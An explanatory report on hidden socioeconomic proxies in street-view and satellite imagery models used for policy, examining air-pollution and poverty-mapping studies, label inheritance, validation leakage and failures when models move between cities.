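# Hidden socioeconomic proxies in street and satellite imagery models used for public policy

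## How images become estimates, and what a proxy is

Street-level and satellite imagery models are programs that estimate facts about a place from pictures of it. Street-level images are taken from the road, for instance by Google Street View cars, volunteers who upload to Mapillary, or cameras on city vehicles. Researchers have used both kinds of image to estimate income, air pollution, illness, crime and voting, mostly because pictures are cheap and recent in places where surveys and monitoring stations are slow, costly or missing. Public bodies have begun to use these estimates in their decisions.

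Hardly any of these quantities is visible. A photograph of a street shows houses, cars, trees, shopfronts and tarmac, not nitrogen dioxide levels or diabetes diagnoses, and nearly all of those visible features vary with how much money the residents have. A model can therefore estimate pollution tolerably well by estimating wealth, and its test score may look no different from that of a model that responds to traffic. Sometimes this does no harm, but sometimes it leads to inspectors being sent to the wrong street.

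### From photograph to decision

*Urban Visual Intelligence* (Zhang, Salazar-Miranda and colleagues, 2023), a review of the field, describes how researchers use each image's coordinates to match it to an existing statistic for that location, such as a pollution level or an obesity rate. This statistic is the label, the value the model learns to predict. Labels usually cover much larger areas than the photographs do. *Measuring social, environmental and health inequalities using deep learning and street imagery* (Suel, Polak and colleagues, 2019) used four images for each of 156,581 London postcodes, but the official statistics covered areas of about 1,600 people, so every postcode in an area had the same label. Some labels are outputs of another model rather than measurements. A land-use regression, for example, estimates pollution from traffic, buildings, population and similar map data.

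Next the pictures become numbers, which may be amounts of recognisable things, such as cars or sky, or a long list of abstract values that a neural network computes. Training then adjusts the model's weights to bring its predictions closer to the labels. The usual measure of closeness is squared error, which is the difference between the label and the prediction, squared and then averaged over all the examples. When the evidence is weak, a guess near the average gives the smallest expected squared error. A model that minimises this error will therefore show shrinkage, meaning that its predictions sit closer to the average than the true values do, and the worst places tend to look less bad on the finished map than they are.

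Researchers test the model on places they kept out of training. R², the commonest score, is the share of variation that the predictions explain:

R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the model) ÷ (mean squared error of guessing the average everywhere)

On R², a perfect model scores 1, and a model no better than guessing the average scores 0. A negative score means that guessing the average would have done better. Many papers instead report a correlation, r, which only measures how closely predictions and true values rise together along a line, so a model can have a high r even if every value it predicts is wrong. Rank correlation is looser still and measures only how well the predictions order places from low to high.

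After testing, the model makes predictions for all the places that have images but no labels. Somebody maps the predictions, and an official uses the map to choose where to send money, a survey team or an inspector. No step after the labelling includes a check of why a prediction is right.

### Cars, pixels and prompts

The best-known early demonstration used only cars. In *Using deep learning and Google Street View to estimate the demographic makeup* (2017), Gebru, Krause and colleagues set out to supplement the American Community Survey, a door-to-door study that costs more than $250 million a year and lags by about two and a half years in smaller places. They gathered 50 million Street View images from 200 US cities. Software found 22 million cars in them, 8% of all the cars in the country, and a neural network sorted these into 2,657 categories by make, model, body type and year. The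 network got the exact category right a third of the time and the make two thirds of the time. Such errors matter less in aggregate, and the team summarized each area in 88 numbers, including the average price of its cars, their fuel economy and the share of each of 58 makes. Simple regressions then used these numbers to estimate income, race, education and vote.

The researchers trained their model on counties whose names begin with A, B or C and tested it on 165 cities in the remaining counties. The estimates correlated with the true figures at 0.82 for median household income, 0.81 for the share of Black residents, 0.87 for Asian residents, 0.77 for White residents and 0.73 for Barack Obama's share of the 2008 vote. For single voting precincts of about a thousand people each, the vote correlation fell to 0.57. Comparing the number of sedans and pickup trucks also predicted a city's vote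 without any regression. A city with more sedans had an 88% chance of having voted Democratic, and one with more pickups had an 82% chance of having voted Republican. Estimates of the percentage of farmers had no correlation with the true figures (r = 0.0).

A companion paper, *Fine-Grained Car Detection for Visual Census Estimation* (Gebru, Krause and colleagues, 2017), used the same cars to predict other outcomes. The correlation for burglary rates by city was r = 0.61. The best single predictor of crime in a zip code was the number of cars per image, with correlations of 0.31 for crimes against people and 0.36 for crimes against property. The paper also lists pollution among the things it predicted, which overstates the result. It compared each state's average fuel economy with its carbon footprint from transport (r = −0.66), which gives no information about the air on any particular street.

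Feeding detected objects into a regression is still common. *Urban visual intelligence* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used the whole scene instead of cars. Software labelled every pixel in 27 million images as sky, façade, sidewalk, trees or another category, and the shares of these categories made up 13 features for a regression in each of seven US metropolitan areas. At best, the features explained 87% of the variation in how many people drive to work alone, 68% in physical inactivity, 64% in violent crime and 48% in cancer. But the test was easier than the car study's, because Fan and colleagues picked test neighbourhoods at random within the same metropolitan areas. Adjacent neighbourhoods resemble each other, and a test neighbourhood could border several training ones. Spatially blocked validation prevents this by keeping whole areas out of training, and the car study's split by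 county came close to it.

Anyone can read the weights of such a regression, but it can only use features the researchers thought to count. A network trained on raw images can use features that nobody specified. Suel and colleagues passed each London photograph through a network already trained to recognise everyday objects, which gave 4,096 numbers per image. They then trained further layers to sort places into ten bands, from worst-off to best-off. (They minimised a classification error rather than squared error, but the argument about proxies below is the same for both.) They used the same images and method to predict twelve outcomes, with correlations ranging from 0.86 for mean income and for the quality of the living environment down to 0.66 for self-reported health and 0.57 for crime.

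One of those results suggests that such networks can detect more than wealth in street photographs. Living-environment deprivation, an index of housing condition, air quality and road crashes, correlated only weakly with the other eleven outcomes (0.28 on average), and in London it was high even in some rich central districts. The network still predicted it as well as it predicted income.

The newest design skips training for the task. Researchers instead show a street image to a vision-language model, a general AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, and ask it for an estimate. *CityLens* (Liu, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 such models on 11 indicators in 17 cities. It compared three methods: asking for the value outright ("What's the percentage of the population commuting by public transit in this census tract?"), asking for a score between 0.0 and 9.9, and having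 the model rate 13 visual features, then feeding the ratings to a regression. The first two methods mostly produced low or negative R², and many answers fell close to the city-wide average, an extreme form of shrinkage. The ratings worked better, with an R² of up to 0.59 for building height, but no model passed 0.11 for violent crime. Extra training on the task helped a good deal, and one small model reached 0.87 for building height and 0.54 for the share of residents with a degree. All 17 models are now several generations old, so the scores are little guide to what current ones can do.

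Liu and colleagues criticised one model's stated reasoning about a neighbourhood's mental health because it focused on a few old, modest houses and left out well-kept seafront apartments and the calming effect of the water. Even if the model had weighed the right buildings, it would still have been estimating mental health from the quality of the housing.

### Why training favours anything that goes along with the label

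A model trained to minimise squared error gives weight to features that reduce the error, whether or not they have a causal link to the label. Any feature that correlates with the label can reduce the error, provided the other features have not already supplied the same information. Machine-learning researchers call the unwanted cases spurious correlations or shortcuts. The standard example, which *ShortcutProbe* (2025) repeats, is a classifier that recognises waterbirds by the water behind them. The paper notes that a high score alone cannot distinguish a sound model from one that is "right for the wrong reasons".

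A model can rely on a proxy even when the real cause is visible, because an image rarely shows that cause perfectly. Suppose, as an invented example, that traffic alone sets pollution and that wealth correlates with both at −0.6. A photograph catches one moment, so suppose also that half the variance in its vehicle count reflects average traffic and half is noise. A regression on the vehicle count alone reaches an R² of 0.50. Adding wealth raises R² to 0.61, with a weight of −0.37 on wealth, even though wealth affects pollution here only through traffic. Wealth improves the estimate because it is correlated with average traffic, and a single photograph records housing, a sign of wealth, more reliably than it records average traffic. If the photographs measured average traffic exactly, the weight on wealth would be zero.

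Neural networks may rely on shortcuts more heavily than this. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves a theorem about a small network learning a rule that combines two inputs, neither of which is useful alone. A simpler feature also correlates with the right answer. During training, this feature competes with the true rule and eventually suppresses it, and it always prevails when the correlation is as strong as possible. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) likewise found in experiments that shortcuts were easier to learn the more strongly they correlated with the label. Neither paper is about cities. Wealth may plausibly be the easy feature in a street scene, and exhaust or illness the hard one, but this needs evidence for each outcome.

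### Proxies, confounders and mediators

A proxy is a feature that predicts the target because the two are correlated, though it is neither the target nor a cause of it. Sedans are a proxy for the Democratic vote because they help predict it, but swapping a pickup for a sedan presumably wouldn't change how its owner votes.

A confounder is a factor that affects both what the street looks like and the outcome. Income is the usual one. Richer households keep up their front gardens, and they also have less diabetes, for reasons of diet, work and medical care unrelated to gardens. Tidy gardens in photographs will then work as a proxy that predicts low diabetes, because income affects both.

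A mediator is a step on the causal path from the street to the outcome. If adding a decent pavement to a street makes people walk more, and walking more lowers their weight, then physical activity is the mediator between the pavement and obesity. In this case, a model that detects pavements is detecting something a city could usefully change.

A photograph doesn't show which of these roles a feature plays. Street trees may cool the air and encourage walking, but they may also simply be more common in expensive districts. The same factor can also play different roles. Hajat, Diez-Roux and colleagues (2013), in *Air Pollution and Individual and Neighborhood Socioeconomic Status*, point out that a neighbourhood's status can confound the link between pollution and health if status affects health other than through air pollution. Where poor people are ill because their air is dirty, pollution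 mediates the link between status and illness.

### Encoded, redundant, used

"The model relies on wealth" can mean several things, and the evidence for them differs.

The weakest claim is that wealth is encoded, meaning that someone can recover it from the model's internal features. The London study shows this clearly. The 4,096 numbers describing each photograph were the same whichever outcome the team was predicting, and income could be recovered from them at r = 0.86. The networks for health, crime and overcrowding therefore all had information about income in their inputs, but this doesn't show whether they used it.

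A stronger finding would be that the image is redundant, meaning it adds little beyond wealth data. Testing this requires a non-image baseline, which predicts the outcome for the same place from neighbouring values or public records. In a similar test, Fan and colleagues predicted each outcome from population, age, race and distance to downtown, then added the street features, which raised R² by 5% to 25%. The baseline left out income, so some of that gain could come from income differences visible in the façades.

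The strongest claim is that the model used wealth, meaning that its prediction changes when only the wealth cue changes. To test this, researchers could replace the parked cars in an image with cheaper ones, leave the traffic alone, and see whether the estimated pollution goes up. In a regression on 88 car attributes, the weights show directly whether the model uses the cue, but a network trained on raw images has to be tested by experiment.

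Two kinds of audit can test these findings. An explanation audit uses heatmaps over the image, scores for each feature, or tests for a concept such as "expensive housing" to inspect what a model appears to rely on. A behavioural audit changes or withholds inputs to see how the predictions change, or compares errors between groups. Only a test that changes the input can establish that the model uses a feature, because a model can encode a feature without using it, and images that are redundant with wealth data may have led to the same estimates through different information.

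### When a proxy is harmless and when it misleads

A proxy is often good enough for describing an area. If an agency wants a rough income figure between surveys, it doesn't matter that cars do not cause income. The agency does need to check routinely that the relationship between cars and income still holds, since a change in the car market would break it.

Choosing an intervention based on an image feature assumes that changing the feature will change the outcome. In the companion car paper, Gebru and colleagues found that parked cars predict crime, and mentioned that some police departments were helping to design neighbourhoods with fewer cars on the street to reduce it. Removing cars might reduce crime because parked cars can be broken into, but dense districts have more people to rob as well as more parked cars, and a correlation of 0.36 cannot separate the two explanations. The same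 problem affects evaluation. If a city repaints its façades, a pollution model that uses wealth cues will predict cleaner air even if pollution hasn't changed.

Moving a model to a new city can do worse damage, as an invented example shows. Let *p* be pollution and *w* wealth, both standardised within each city to mean 0 and variance 1. In city A they correlate at −0.6: richer districts have cleaner air. In city B they correlate at +0.6, say because the rich live downtown among the traffic. A model whose only information is wealth predicts *b* × *w*. Where the correlation is *r*, its mean squared error is

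1 − 2*br* + *b*²

which is smallest when *b* = *r*. Training in city A therefore gives *b* = −0.6. Guessing the average has an error of 1 in either city, so R² is 1 minus the model's error:

| | Mean squared error | R² |
|---|---|---|
| City A (*r* = −0.6) | 1 − 2(−0.6)(−0.6) + 0.36 = 1 − 0.72 + 0.36 = 0.64 | 1 − 0.64 = 0.36 |
| City B (*r* = +0.6) | 1 − 2(−0.6)(0.6) + 0.36 = 1 + 0.72 + 0.36 = 2.08 | 1 − 2.08 = −1.08 |

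In city B the model performs more than twice as badly as no model, and it ranks districts in reverse, marking the poor, cleaner ones as polluted. Nothing in the city A test indicated that this would happen, and the R² of 0.36 there is respectable for this field.

The relationship between neighbourhood status and air pollution reverses in some places. Hajat and colleagues compared estimated pollution at the homes of about 6,100 people in six US areas and found cleaner air in higher-status neighbourhoods in most of them. In New York, however, each standard deviation increase in neighbourhood income was associated with 3.09 parts per billion more nitrogen oxides. Results in Europe are also mixed. Costantino, Sera and colleagues (2025), in *Social Inequalities in Exposure to Air Pollution in the EPIC Cohorts*, cite studies that found dirtier air in deprived areas of Paris and London, dirtier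 air among affluent people in Rome, and neither pattern in Rotterdam or Bristol. *Socioeconomic Inequalities in the External Exposome in European Cohorts* used data on 25 million people in seven countries and found more traffic pollution in higher-status areas in most cohorts.

Wealth also looks different from city to city. In *Do poverty and wealth look the same the world over?*, Suel, Muller and colleagues (2023) trained networks to sort neighbourhoods into tenths by income in 12 cities in five rich countries. When tested in the city they were trained on, the networks misplaced the richest and poorest neighbourhoods by 1.1 to 1.3 tenths on average. In other cities, the average error was 2.4 to 2.7 tenths. A network trained in Atlanta, where many poor people live in leafy low-density suburbs, misplaced London's poorest areas by 3.7 tenths. A little local data corrects much of this kind of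 error. In the earlier London study, retraining on 1% of another English city's images brought the average correlation back up from around 0.7 to between 0.74 and 0.78.

Even within one city, the model can fail to rank places with similar incomes. If the government of city A wants to help only its poorest districts, starting with the most polluted, the model will be little use because those districts have about the same wealth and so get about the same prediction. If the relationship between wealth and pollution is linear, 64% of the variation in city A's pollution is between places of equal wealth, and the model has no information about that part. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) describes the same pattern across machine learning, where average accuracy may be high while performance on some subgroups is unacceptably poor. In this example, the subgroup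 is the poorest districts, which the policy is meant to help.

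## Air pollution models and the labels they learn from

*Estimating Black Carbon Concentration from Urban Traffic Using Vision-Based Machine Learning* (Zakaria, Xu and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost of a regulatory-grade air pollution monitoring station at several hundred thousand dollars. Even the United States has only two to five monitors per million inhabitants, according to a figure cited in *How to predict on-road air pollution based on street view images* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2024). Traffic pollution can change noticeably within tens of metres, so most streets have no measurement that applies to them. A neural network needs many thousands of labelled images, but a city has a few dozen stations at best, so researchers usually take the missing labels from another model's output.

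That other model is often a land-use regression, which analysts fit at the sites where they have measurements and then apply to every point on the map. Marshall, Koolik and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Methods and Models that Promote Equity in Ambient Air Quality*, say that the method often gives detail finer than 100 metres, but that it generally can't attribute pollution to particular sources and does badly where pollution doesn't follow land use. The main alternative is a dispersion model, which calculates how emissions spread from roads and other sources given the weather and the shape of the streets.

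### Three cities and their modelled labels

In *What you see is what you breathe?*, Suel, Sorek-Hamer and colleagues (2022) trained networks on labels of this kind in London, New York and Vancouver. They laid a 100-metre grid over each city, took the nearest Google Street View panorama to each grid point, and joined four views from it into one strip. The dataset had about 820,000 images of some 205,000 places. They used ResNet18, an 18-layer image model already trained to recognise everyday objects. They kept its early layers fixed, retrained the last block and changed the output to a single number. They trained separate networks for nitrogen dioxide (NO2), a gas that comes largely from traffic in these cities, and for PM2.5, particles under 2.5 micrometres across.

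The labels were annual averages for 2010, from a different model in each city:

| City | Label model | Main inputs | Correlation with measured NO2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | Dispersion | Distance to roads by type, street-canyon type, weather | 0.49 |
| New York | Land-use regression | Traffic density, bus routes, impervious surface, interior building space, industrial sites, heating and hot-water boilers | 0.79 |
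| Vancouver | Land-use regression | Vehicle density, commercial areas, elevation, population density | 0.86 |

These inputs include roads, buildings and traffic, but not income or race. A street photograph shows much of the roads, buildings and traffic, so a network in New York could get close to the label by recognising wide roads, tarmac and tall buildings, without any information about the air.

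Let *P* be the true pollution at a place, *L* the label, and *e* the label model's error, so that *P* = *L* + *e*. Training adjusts the network's prediction *g* to minimise the average of (*L* − *g*)², which does not include *e*. The best possible prediction is therefore the average label among places that look alike. Suppose the label model has no input for wood stoves. The network will then learn to use a smoking chimney as a predictor only if it correlates with something the label model does include, because the pollution from the smoke itself has no effect on the label.

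Suel and colleagues have some direct evidence that their networks inherited errors from the label models. They compared the relative errors of the image models and the label models at monitoring stations. For NO2 at the 47 stations in New York, the two sets of errors had a correlation of 0.72. Part of that correlation could come from the stations themselves, since one odd reading makes every model look wrong in the same direction. But the errors of a network trained only on the other two cities had a correlation of just 0.08 with the New York label model's errors at the same stations, so the 0.72 seems to come mostly from the labels.

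Photographs rarely show some of the inputs to the label models, such as boilers or the distance to the nearest factory, so the network has to estimate these from whatever correlates with them. That might well include the age and price of the housing. This is the most plausible way for wealth to enter a model whose labels contain no wealth data, but it remains a conjecture.

### How good the fit was

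When Suel and colleagues trained and tested in the same city, the networks reproduced the NO2 labels with an R² of 0.52 to 0.75. For PM2.5, much of which drifts in from elsewhere or forms in the atmosphere, R² ranged from 0.33 to 0.71. The table gives the NO2 results, including Hong Kong and Accra, where the team tested a network trained on all three original cities.

| City tested | Same-city training, against labels | Same-city training, against stations | Trained elsewhere, against labels | Trained elsewhere, against stations | Stations |
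|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 8 |
| New York | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 47 |
| Vancouver | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 4 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | 0.21 | 97 |
| Accra | – | – | – | 0.06 | 35 |

The same-city scores against labels are probably too high because the team assigned grid points to training and test sets at random, with no spatial blocking. The NO2 labels came on a 200-metre raster, so roughly four points of the 100-metre grid shared each label. With three quarters of the points in training, a test point had a 98% chance (1 − 0.25³) of sharing its label with at least one training point. A network that recognised the same terrace from 100 metres down the road could repeat the label it had already seen. In *National Empirical Models of Air Pollution Using Microscale Measures*, Lu, Marshall and colleagues (2021) found that average R² in American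 models based on regulatory monitors was 0.15 to 0.19 lower when they held out whole clusters of monitors than when they held out monitors at random. The drop could be larger or smaller for a dense grid within one city.

The station scores do not use the labels, but outside New York they come from very few stations. London's label model had a correlation of only 0.49 with measured NO2. A network trained to copy it reached 0.90 (the R² of 0.81 in the table), probably in large part because of which eight stations happened to qualify. London's transfer score of 0.67 has the same weakness. It corresponds to a correlation of 0.82, and with eight stations the usual 95% interval is about 0.27 to 0.97. The same network had an R² of 0.18 against London's 94,714 labels.

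Heatmaps, which colour the parts of an image that raised the prediction, highlighted roads, cars and dense buildings. Suel and colleagues chose these examples from places where both the label and the prediction were high, and found the heatmaps harder to interpret where pollution was low or middling. The finished pollution maps are consistent with the highlighted features, since they show major roads and city centres as polluted and have their largest errors in clean areas. This evidence does not establish whether a dense block of buildings raised the estimate as a source of heating fumes, a sign of nearby traffic, or a sign of who lives there.

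### What poor transfer can and cannot show

The transfer results are worse than the table suggests, because these R² values are squared correlations and ignore whether the levels are right. The network trained on New York and London overestimated Vancouver's NO2 by 17 micrograms per cubic metre on average, in a city where the average label was about 10. Suel and colleagues corrected for this by rescaling the predictions to the target city's own mean and standard deviation, σ. After rescaling, the mean squared error against the labels is

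σ² + σ² − 2*r*σ² = 2σ²(1 − *r*)

and R² as one minus the error ratio is therefore 2*r* − 1. With their correlations, this comes to −0.16 for London, 0.20 for New York and −0.44 for Vancouver. In two of the three cities, then, guessing the local average would have beaten the network even after the researchers had supplied the average and the spread. Shrinking the predictions further would bring R² up to *r*², but choosing the right amount of shrinkage requires local measurements too.

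The networks may have failed because they had learned proxies, as in the invented two-city example earlier in the report. But a network that responded only to real sources could fail as well, since a car in Accra may emit far more than a car in Vancouver, and burning wood or charcoal matters in Accra but hardly at all in Vancouver. Pollution levels in the three training cities barely overlapped, and networks predict poorly outside the range they trained on. The labels also differed in kind, so a network tested on London's labels had to match a dispersion model after learning from two land-use regressions. Ordinary land-use regressions, which use no images, also have trouble transferring between cities. Suel and colleagues cite a Vancouver regression that reached an R² of 0.51 in Victoria, a nearby Canadian city, and 0.33 in Seattle.

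Good transfer wouldn't rule out reliance on wealth either, because a network that relies on wealth will transfer quite well if rich districts have cleaner air in both cities.

### Training on measured air

Researchers can avoid inherited labels by collecting their own measurements with mobile instruments. *Using Street View Imagery to Predict Street-Level Particulate Air Pollution* (Qi and Hankey, 2021) was an early study that combined mobile particle measurements with features from about 52,500 Street View images. Zhong and colleagues worked on a much larger scale in Guangzhou, where 314 taxis recorded pollution for two months in 2023. After cleaning, the team had 4.9 million readings, which they averaged into 4,617 grid cells and matched with the shares of 19 visual categories in street images. With random folds, their best model had an R² of 0.11 for NO2, 0.09 for PM2.5 and 0.23 for nitric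 oxide. Better image sampling then improved performance by 4% to 13%.

These scores are far below the 0.52 to 0.75 for modelled labels. Some of the gap must come from noise, because two months of taxi readings give only a rough average, and reducing an image to 19 categories discards much of its detail. But modelled labels are also easier to predict for a bad reason: they are smooth functions of roads and buildings, and real air pollution is not.

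The most informative comparison comes from Amsterdam because it includes a strong baseline without images. Yuan, Kerckhoffs and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Air Pollution Exposure Models with Open-Vocabulary Object Detection and Semantic Segmentation*, used 5.7 million readings from two cars with laboratory-grade instruments, averaged over 50-metre stretches of road. They first predicted pollution from traffic counts, land use and population, then added objects and surfaces detected in 368,000 street images. They checked the NO2 predictions against independent sampling tubes run by the city's health service. Across six versions of the model, adding the images changed R² by −0.01 to +0.05. In the best version, R² rose from 0.63 to 0.65.

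The images were largely redundant with good traffic data, but many cities have no traffic counts. When Yuan and colleagues removed the counts, images improved R² by 0.02 to 0.08 in the same check. Lu and colleagues found that American models using street-level features scored, on average, within about 0.05 of models using conventional map data. Both sets of models also used satellite estimates of pollution and information from neighbouring monitors, which would narrow any difference. Still, images seem a reasonable substitute for missing infrastructure data, provided users understand that they are getting information about infrastructure.

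Other projects try to estimate pollution from the air visible in photographs. Yang (2025), in *PM25Vision*, matched 11,114 Mapillary photographs with same-day PM2.5 readings from 3,261 stations worldwide, and the best network reached an R² of 0.55. This result could be genuine, since haze is visible. But the stations were up to five kilometres from the photographs, and Yang describes an 80–20 split between training and test data without any step to keep each station's photographs in the same set. With an average of 3.4 photographs per station, many stations probably appear in both sets. A network could also recognise roughly which country a photograph shows and predict that country's typical PM2.5 level, in which case its predictions would partly reflect national wealth. Testing the network on stations from countries excluded from training would help check for this.

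In *Beyond here and now*, Nathvani, Vishwanath and colleagues (2023) separated changes in pollution over time from differences between places, which helps show whether a model relies on neighbourhood wealth. They put cameras and instruments at 145 sites in Accra for up to 15 months and paired 1.6 million images with PM2.5 readings taken within 30 seconds. They trained a network to assign each image to one of 11 pollution bands. When trained and tested at the same site, it was correct 30% to 55% of the time, well above a baseline that used no image. A neighbourhood's wealth hardly changes from day to day, so this success can't come from recognising rich and poor districts. The network seems to have used haze and reddish light, and it did best in the season when Saharan dust blows over the city (58% correct, against 35% otherwise).

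At a different fixed site, the advantage over the baseline fell to about one percentage point. Training on about 120 sites with a tenth as many images helped, but accuracy at unseen sites was still only 17.5%. The evidence that the models detect real pollution is therefore strongest for changes over time at one camera, but an official choosing between districts needs to know how pollution differs between places.

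### Which cues are sources

Vehicles are the clearest pollution source that a camera can record. In Guangzhou, nitric oxide correlated most strongly with trucks. Zakaria and colleagues filmed traffic in downtown Toronto beside an instrument that measures black carbon, the soot from incomplete combustion. Cars stopped in the nearest lane were among the strongest predictors of black carbon, which is physically plausible because cars emit more when they pull away.

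The main Toronto result needs caution because R² fell from 0.72 to 0.30 when the team kept 15-minute windows whole instead of splitting 30-second samples at random. They had only 124 minutes of recordings, which they call too few for a robust test. Wind speed was the strongest predictor, which they attribute to wind dispersing soot. But their data summary shows that wind speed barely varied within each of the four recording sessions and that its ranges did not overlap between sessions, so it identified the session. The two windier sessions also had more black carbon on average (828 and 730 nanograms per cubic metre, against 391 and 502), the opposite of what dispersal would produce. The model may therefore have used wind speed largely as a proxy for the day and street, even though the camera pointed straight at exhaust pipes.

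Amsterdam's simpler models allow a closer look, because anyone can read their weights. One of them estimates NO2, in micrograms per cubic metre, as

constant + 0.17 × (traffic lights) + 35.6 × (share of wall) + 11.6 × (share of road) + 11.2 × (share of grass) + terms for land use, traffic and population

Grass has almost the same weight as road. Yuan and colleagues explain that grass in these pictures often lies on highway verges and medians, and that walls are often tunnel walls. These weights describe Amsterdam well enough, but they would be a perverse guide to policy. If the city turned a tenth of the view from bare soil to lawn, the model would add 1.1 micrograms to its estimate. Cars, trucks and buses, which do emit NO2, got no weight, probably because traffic counts already covered them and a single photograph shows only what happens to be parked there.

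Chimneys are harder to classify as a pollution source or a proxy. They raised the estimates of ultrafine particles, and Yuan and colleagues regard them as evidence of wood stoves and heating that no register records. If so, the images revealed a real source missing from the map data, which is the best argument for using images. But a chimney may also mark older housing, and a photograph doesn't show whether it is in use. Debris in Accra is more clearly a proxy. It helped to predict PM2.5 although, as Nathvani and colleagues say, it isn't a source. Debris is easier to see in daylight and when no crowd is blocking the view.

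The same visual cue can even be linked to higher pollution in one city and lower pollution in another. In Guangzhou, nitrogen oxides were lower where buildings filled the image and higher where there was open sky, because the most polluted roads ran along the edge of the centre. A network that had learned from New York or London to associate dense buildings with NO2 would presumably make wrong predictions for central Guangzhou.

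### Whether anyone has tested for income or race

No published study appears to test whether a street-image pollution model relies on income or race. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Air Pollution and Respiratory Health Prediction* (2026) notes that air-quality prediction studies often report only aggregate performance and seldom assess fairness between groups. In the closest work, Lu and colleagues compared their models' errors near monitors in low-income minority areas with errors elsewhere. They saw no obvious difference for most pollutants, but for PM10, a coarser class of particles, the models tended to underestimate pollution in low-income minority areas and overestimate it elsewhere.

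This is a useful behavioural audit, but it measures error rather than reliance on wealth. A model could rely heavily on wealth and still have equal errors in both groups if wealth predicted pollution equally well in each. A model that ignored wealth could also do badly in poor districts because those districts had no monitors.

The models' reliance on infrastructure is documented. Infrastructure appears in the inputs of the label models and in the Amsterdam weights, and the heatmaps are at least consistent with reliance on it. Reliance on wealth is inferred. The earlier London study recovered income from general-purpose image features much like those that the pollution networks start from. Marshall and colleagues report that low-income groups and people of colour in the United States breathe dirtier air, with race often the stronger predictor, and they warn that inputs such as population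 density and closeness to roads may correlate with both pollution and social status. Training gives weight to whatever reduces error, so some reliance on wealth is likely, but nobody has shown that a pollution estimate changes when only the signs of wealth in the picture change.

One result counts against wealth as the main cue for NO2. In Hajat and colleagues' New York data, richer neighbourhoods had more polluted air, the reverse of some findings from London. A network that had learned from London to associate poverty with pollution should have ranked New York's streets in reverse. But predictions from the network that Suel and colleagues trained on London and Vancouver correlated with New York's labels at 0.60, the best of the three transfer results. The network may have learned a different pattern from Vancouver, and wealth could still have had a smaller influence, but roads and tall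 buildings explain the result more easily.

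## Satellite wealth maps and the difference between town and country

Wealth is a suspect proxy in a pollution model, but it is what a poverty map is meant to estimate, so the concern here is that the model may rely on how built-up a place looks. Satellite images show towns as dense roofs, paved roads and lights at night, and in most countries townspeople own more than villagers do. A model can therefore rank a whole country's settlements fairly well by distinguishing town from country, even if it can barely separate a poor village from a better-off one, or a slum from a suburb.

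### How researchers match surveys to satellite images

Most of the labels come from the Demographic and Health Surveys (DHS), a programme of household interviews that has covered more than 90 low- and middle-income countries. Interviewers record whether a household has things such as a television, a car, a flush toilet or a finished floor, but not its income or spending. Statisticians combine the answers into a wealth index, usually with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the answers that varies most between households. Researchers then average the index over each cluster, roughly a village or an urban neighbourhood, and pair the average with a satellite image centred on the cluster's coordinates.

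To protect respondents' privacy, the survey organisers shift each cluster's published coordinates at random, by up to 2 kilometres in towns and up to 10 in the countryside, according to *Leveraging Compact Satellite Embeddings and Graph Neural Networks for Large-Scale Poverty Mapping* (2025). Each satellite image therefore has to be large enough to include the real location most of the time. Yeh, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Using publicly available satellite imagery and deep learning to understand economic well-being*, used squares 6.72 kilometres on a side. At that size, the images of two neighbourhoods a kilometre apart overlap by 80% to 85%, so the model gets almost the same input for a slum and for the comfortable district next to it.

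The label can favour towns too. Wealth indices often count electricity, toilets or the water supply, so a model that detects infrastructure is detecting part of what the index measures. But such an index may miss people who have a power connection and a television and still can't afford enough food. In *Decision-Centered Evaluation of Machine Learning Poverty Maps*, Algama, Chandana and colleagues (2026) built an index of this kind from Sri Lanka's 2012 census, covering 13,985 local divisions. When they compared it with official estimates of consumption poverty, which count people whose spending falls below a poverty line, the index identified only 17 of the 25 poorest districts. All 1,925 divisions that they labelled poor were rural, so a model trained on these labels will learn that poor places are rural. The pollution networks picked up errors from the models that produced their labels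 in much the same way.

### How much a model can score from one fact

An invented example shows how far the difference between town and country can carry a model. Suppose that half of a country's places are rural, with a mean wealth of −1, and half are urban, with a mean of +1. Within each group, wealth has a variance of 0.5. The group means lie 1 away from the national average of 0, which adds a variance of 1, so

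total variance = 1 + 0.5 = 1.5

A model that distinguishes only between rural and urban places predicts −1 for every rural place and +1 for every urban one. Its mean squared error is 0.5, the variance within the groups.

| Where the model is tested | Mean squared error of the model | Mean squared error of guessing the average | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole country | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 − 0.5/1.5 = 0.67 |
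| Rural places only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Urban places only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

If wealth follows a bell curve within each group, the model's national rank correlation is 0.83. It can't rank places within a group, because it gives them all the same prediction.

If an aid programme uses this model to find the poorest fifth of all places, it will choose rural places but have to pick among them at random. About 40% of rural places belong to the country's poorest fifth, so about 40% of its choices will be right, twice the rate of picking at random from the whole country. If the programme instead targeted the poorest fifth of villages, 20% of its choices would be right, the same as picking villages at random.

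### Ten countries

Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock (2023), in *Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps*, tested how closely real maps resemble this. They used DHS data for Colombia, Honduras, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Peru and the Philippines, household income for the United States, and estimated consumption per head for India. For Mexico, they built an asset index for each municipality. Places in each dataset were already classified as urban or rural.

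The team described the images using MOSAIKS, a public collection of about 4,000 numbers for each square kilometre of the Earth's land. A network with random, untrained weights computes these numbers, so they are not tuned to wealth or anything else. The team averaged them over each place and fed them into a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights to avoid fitting noise. They trained it on a random three quarters of the places in a country, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 100 times. Random splits are an easier test than spatially blocked ones. Aiken and colleagues argue that random splits suit the usual job of such maps, filling gaps between surveyed places, but the scores would probably be lower in a region with no survey.

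Nationally, the maps had a rank correlation with measured wealth of 0.71 to 0.83, depending on the country. The correlation ranged from 0.51 to 0.74 within urban areas and from 0.40 to 0.82 within rural areas. In every country, at least one of the urban and rural correlations was more than 0.09 below the national figure. The correlation was higher within urban areas in Colombia, Peru and the United States, and higher within rural areas in the other seven countries.

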